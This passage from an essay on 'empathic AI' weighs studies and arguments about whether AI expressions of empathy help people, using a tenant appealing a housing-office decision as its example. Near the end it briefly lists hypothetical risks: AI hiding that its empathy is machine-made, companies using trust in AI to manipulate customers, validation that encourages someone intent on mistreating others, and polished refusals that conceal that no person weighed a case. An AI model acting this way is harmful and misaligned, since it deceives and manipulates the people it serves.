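Tagesson and Stenseke answer with a study in which people who learned to think of empathy as unlimited became more empathic, for example more willing to hug someone from another group. They doubt that anyone would value such a hug less after learning that the hugger thought his empathy was unlimited. This is a fair point about beliefs, but the hug still takes a moment of the hugger's life, whatever he believes.

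The Penn State experiments raise a different difficulty for Perry. Participants thought AI had put *more* effort into its replies than humans had, and they found replies more empathic when more effort seemed to have gone into them. Wenger cautions that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. The link between effort and empathy was also stronger for human replies, as Perry would expect.

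Tagesson and Stenseke suggest building an algorithm for each person that would treat her as more important than anyone else and become closer to her over time. They think people would then accept the care as authentic. Such a companion might comfort the tenant, but an office couldn't use it to allocate flats, because it would have to favour her and the family of five at once. It would also be easy to copy, and if everyone had a machine that put them first, the tenant couldn't tell from hers how much she matters to the office.

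### Recognition

*The Fundamental Fallacy of “Empathic AI”*, in the *Hastings Center Report*, makes an objection that doesn't depend on shared feeling or effort. It uses the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's idea of *recognition*, which roughly means treating somebody as a person with a point of view and claims of her own. Hegel held that recognition has to be mutual, because being acknowledged by someone means something only if you acknowledge them too. The article argues that patients can justifiably expect recognition from a clinician, and that honesty and respect for autonomy depend on it. A chatbot can't provide recognition but imitates the way people express it, which the article calls an "alienating absurdity".

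The argument applies to the housing office too, though a tenant expects less intimacy from an official than from a doctor. She wants the office to acknowledge that it made her a promise and that she was entitled to rely on it, and only the office can do that. A model's sentence "We are sorry that we did not consult you" is an apology only if somebody at the office has decided to apologise and would stand by it. The same is true of a sentence drafted by a human secretary. So the objection allows a model to help with the wording, as long as a person has read the complaint and accepts what the letter admits.

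*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, asks whether AI's expressions of empathy do people any good, leaving aside whether AI can really empathise. It notes that people often tell virtual agents things they would hide from a person, because they worry less about being judged, and that they feel as good afterwards as when they confide in somebody. In the researchers' informal tests, an early version of ChatGPT didn't express less empathy over time or favour one ethnic or religious group, and it declined to give unfair preference to someone it had expressed empathy for. These results address one of the complaints about human empathy made by Paul Bloom, a co-author of the article.

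Inzlicht and colleagues also list serious risks. Hiding that the empathy comes from AI would be dishonest. People who get used to a listener that never tires may become less patient with human listeners, and people who let AI console others for them may get worse at consoling people themselves. A company could use customers' trust in the AI to manipulate them. A system that validates everyone may encourage someone who means to mistreat the people close to him.

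Jason D'Cruz, who co-wrote this paper, also wrote the article with Kidder that defends the right to be an exception. The two positions are more compatible than they first appear, because one concerns comfort and the other judgement. If someone wants comfort, a machine that makes her feel better has given her much of what she wanted. But feeling heard isn't enough when she wants a fair decision, because a model could write her a refusal so considerate that she never suspects that nobody weighed her reasons.

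So the tenant might sleep better after telling a chatbot how much she misses her sister, even though she knows it is a machine. But she would have every right to be angry if the office had sent her the chatbot instead of an answer to her appeal.
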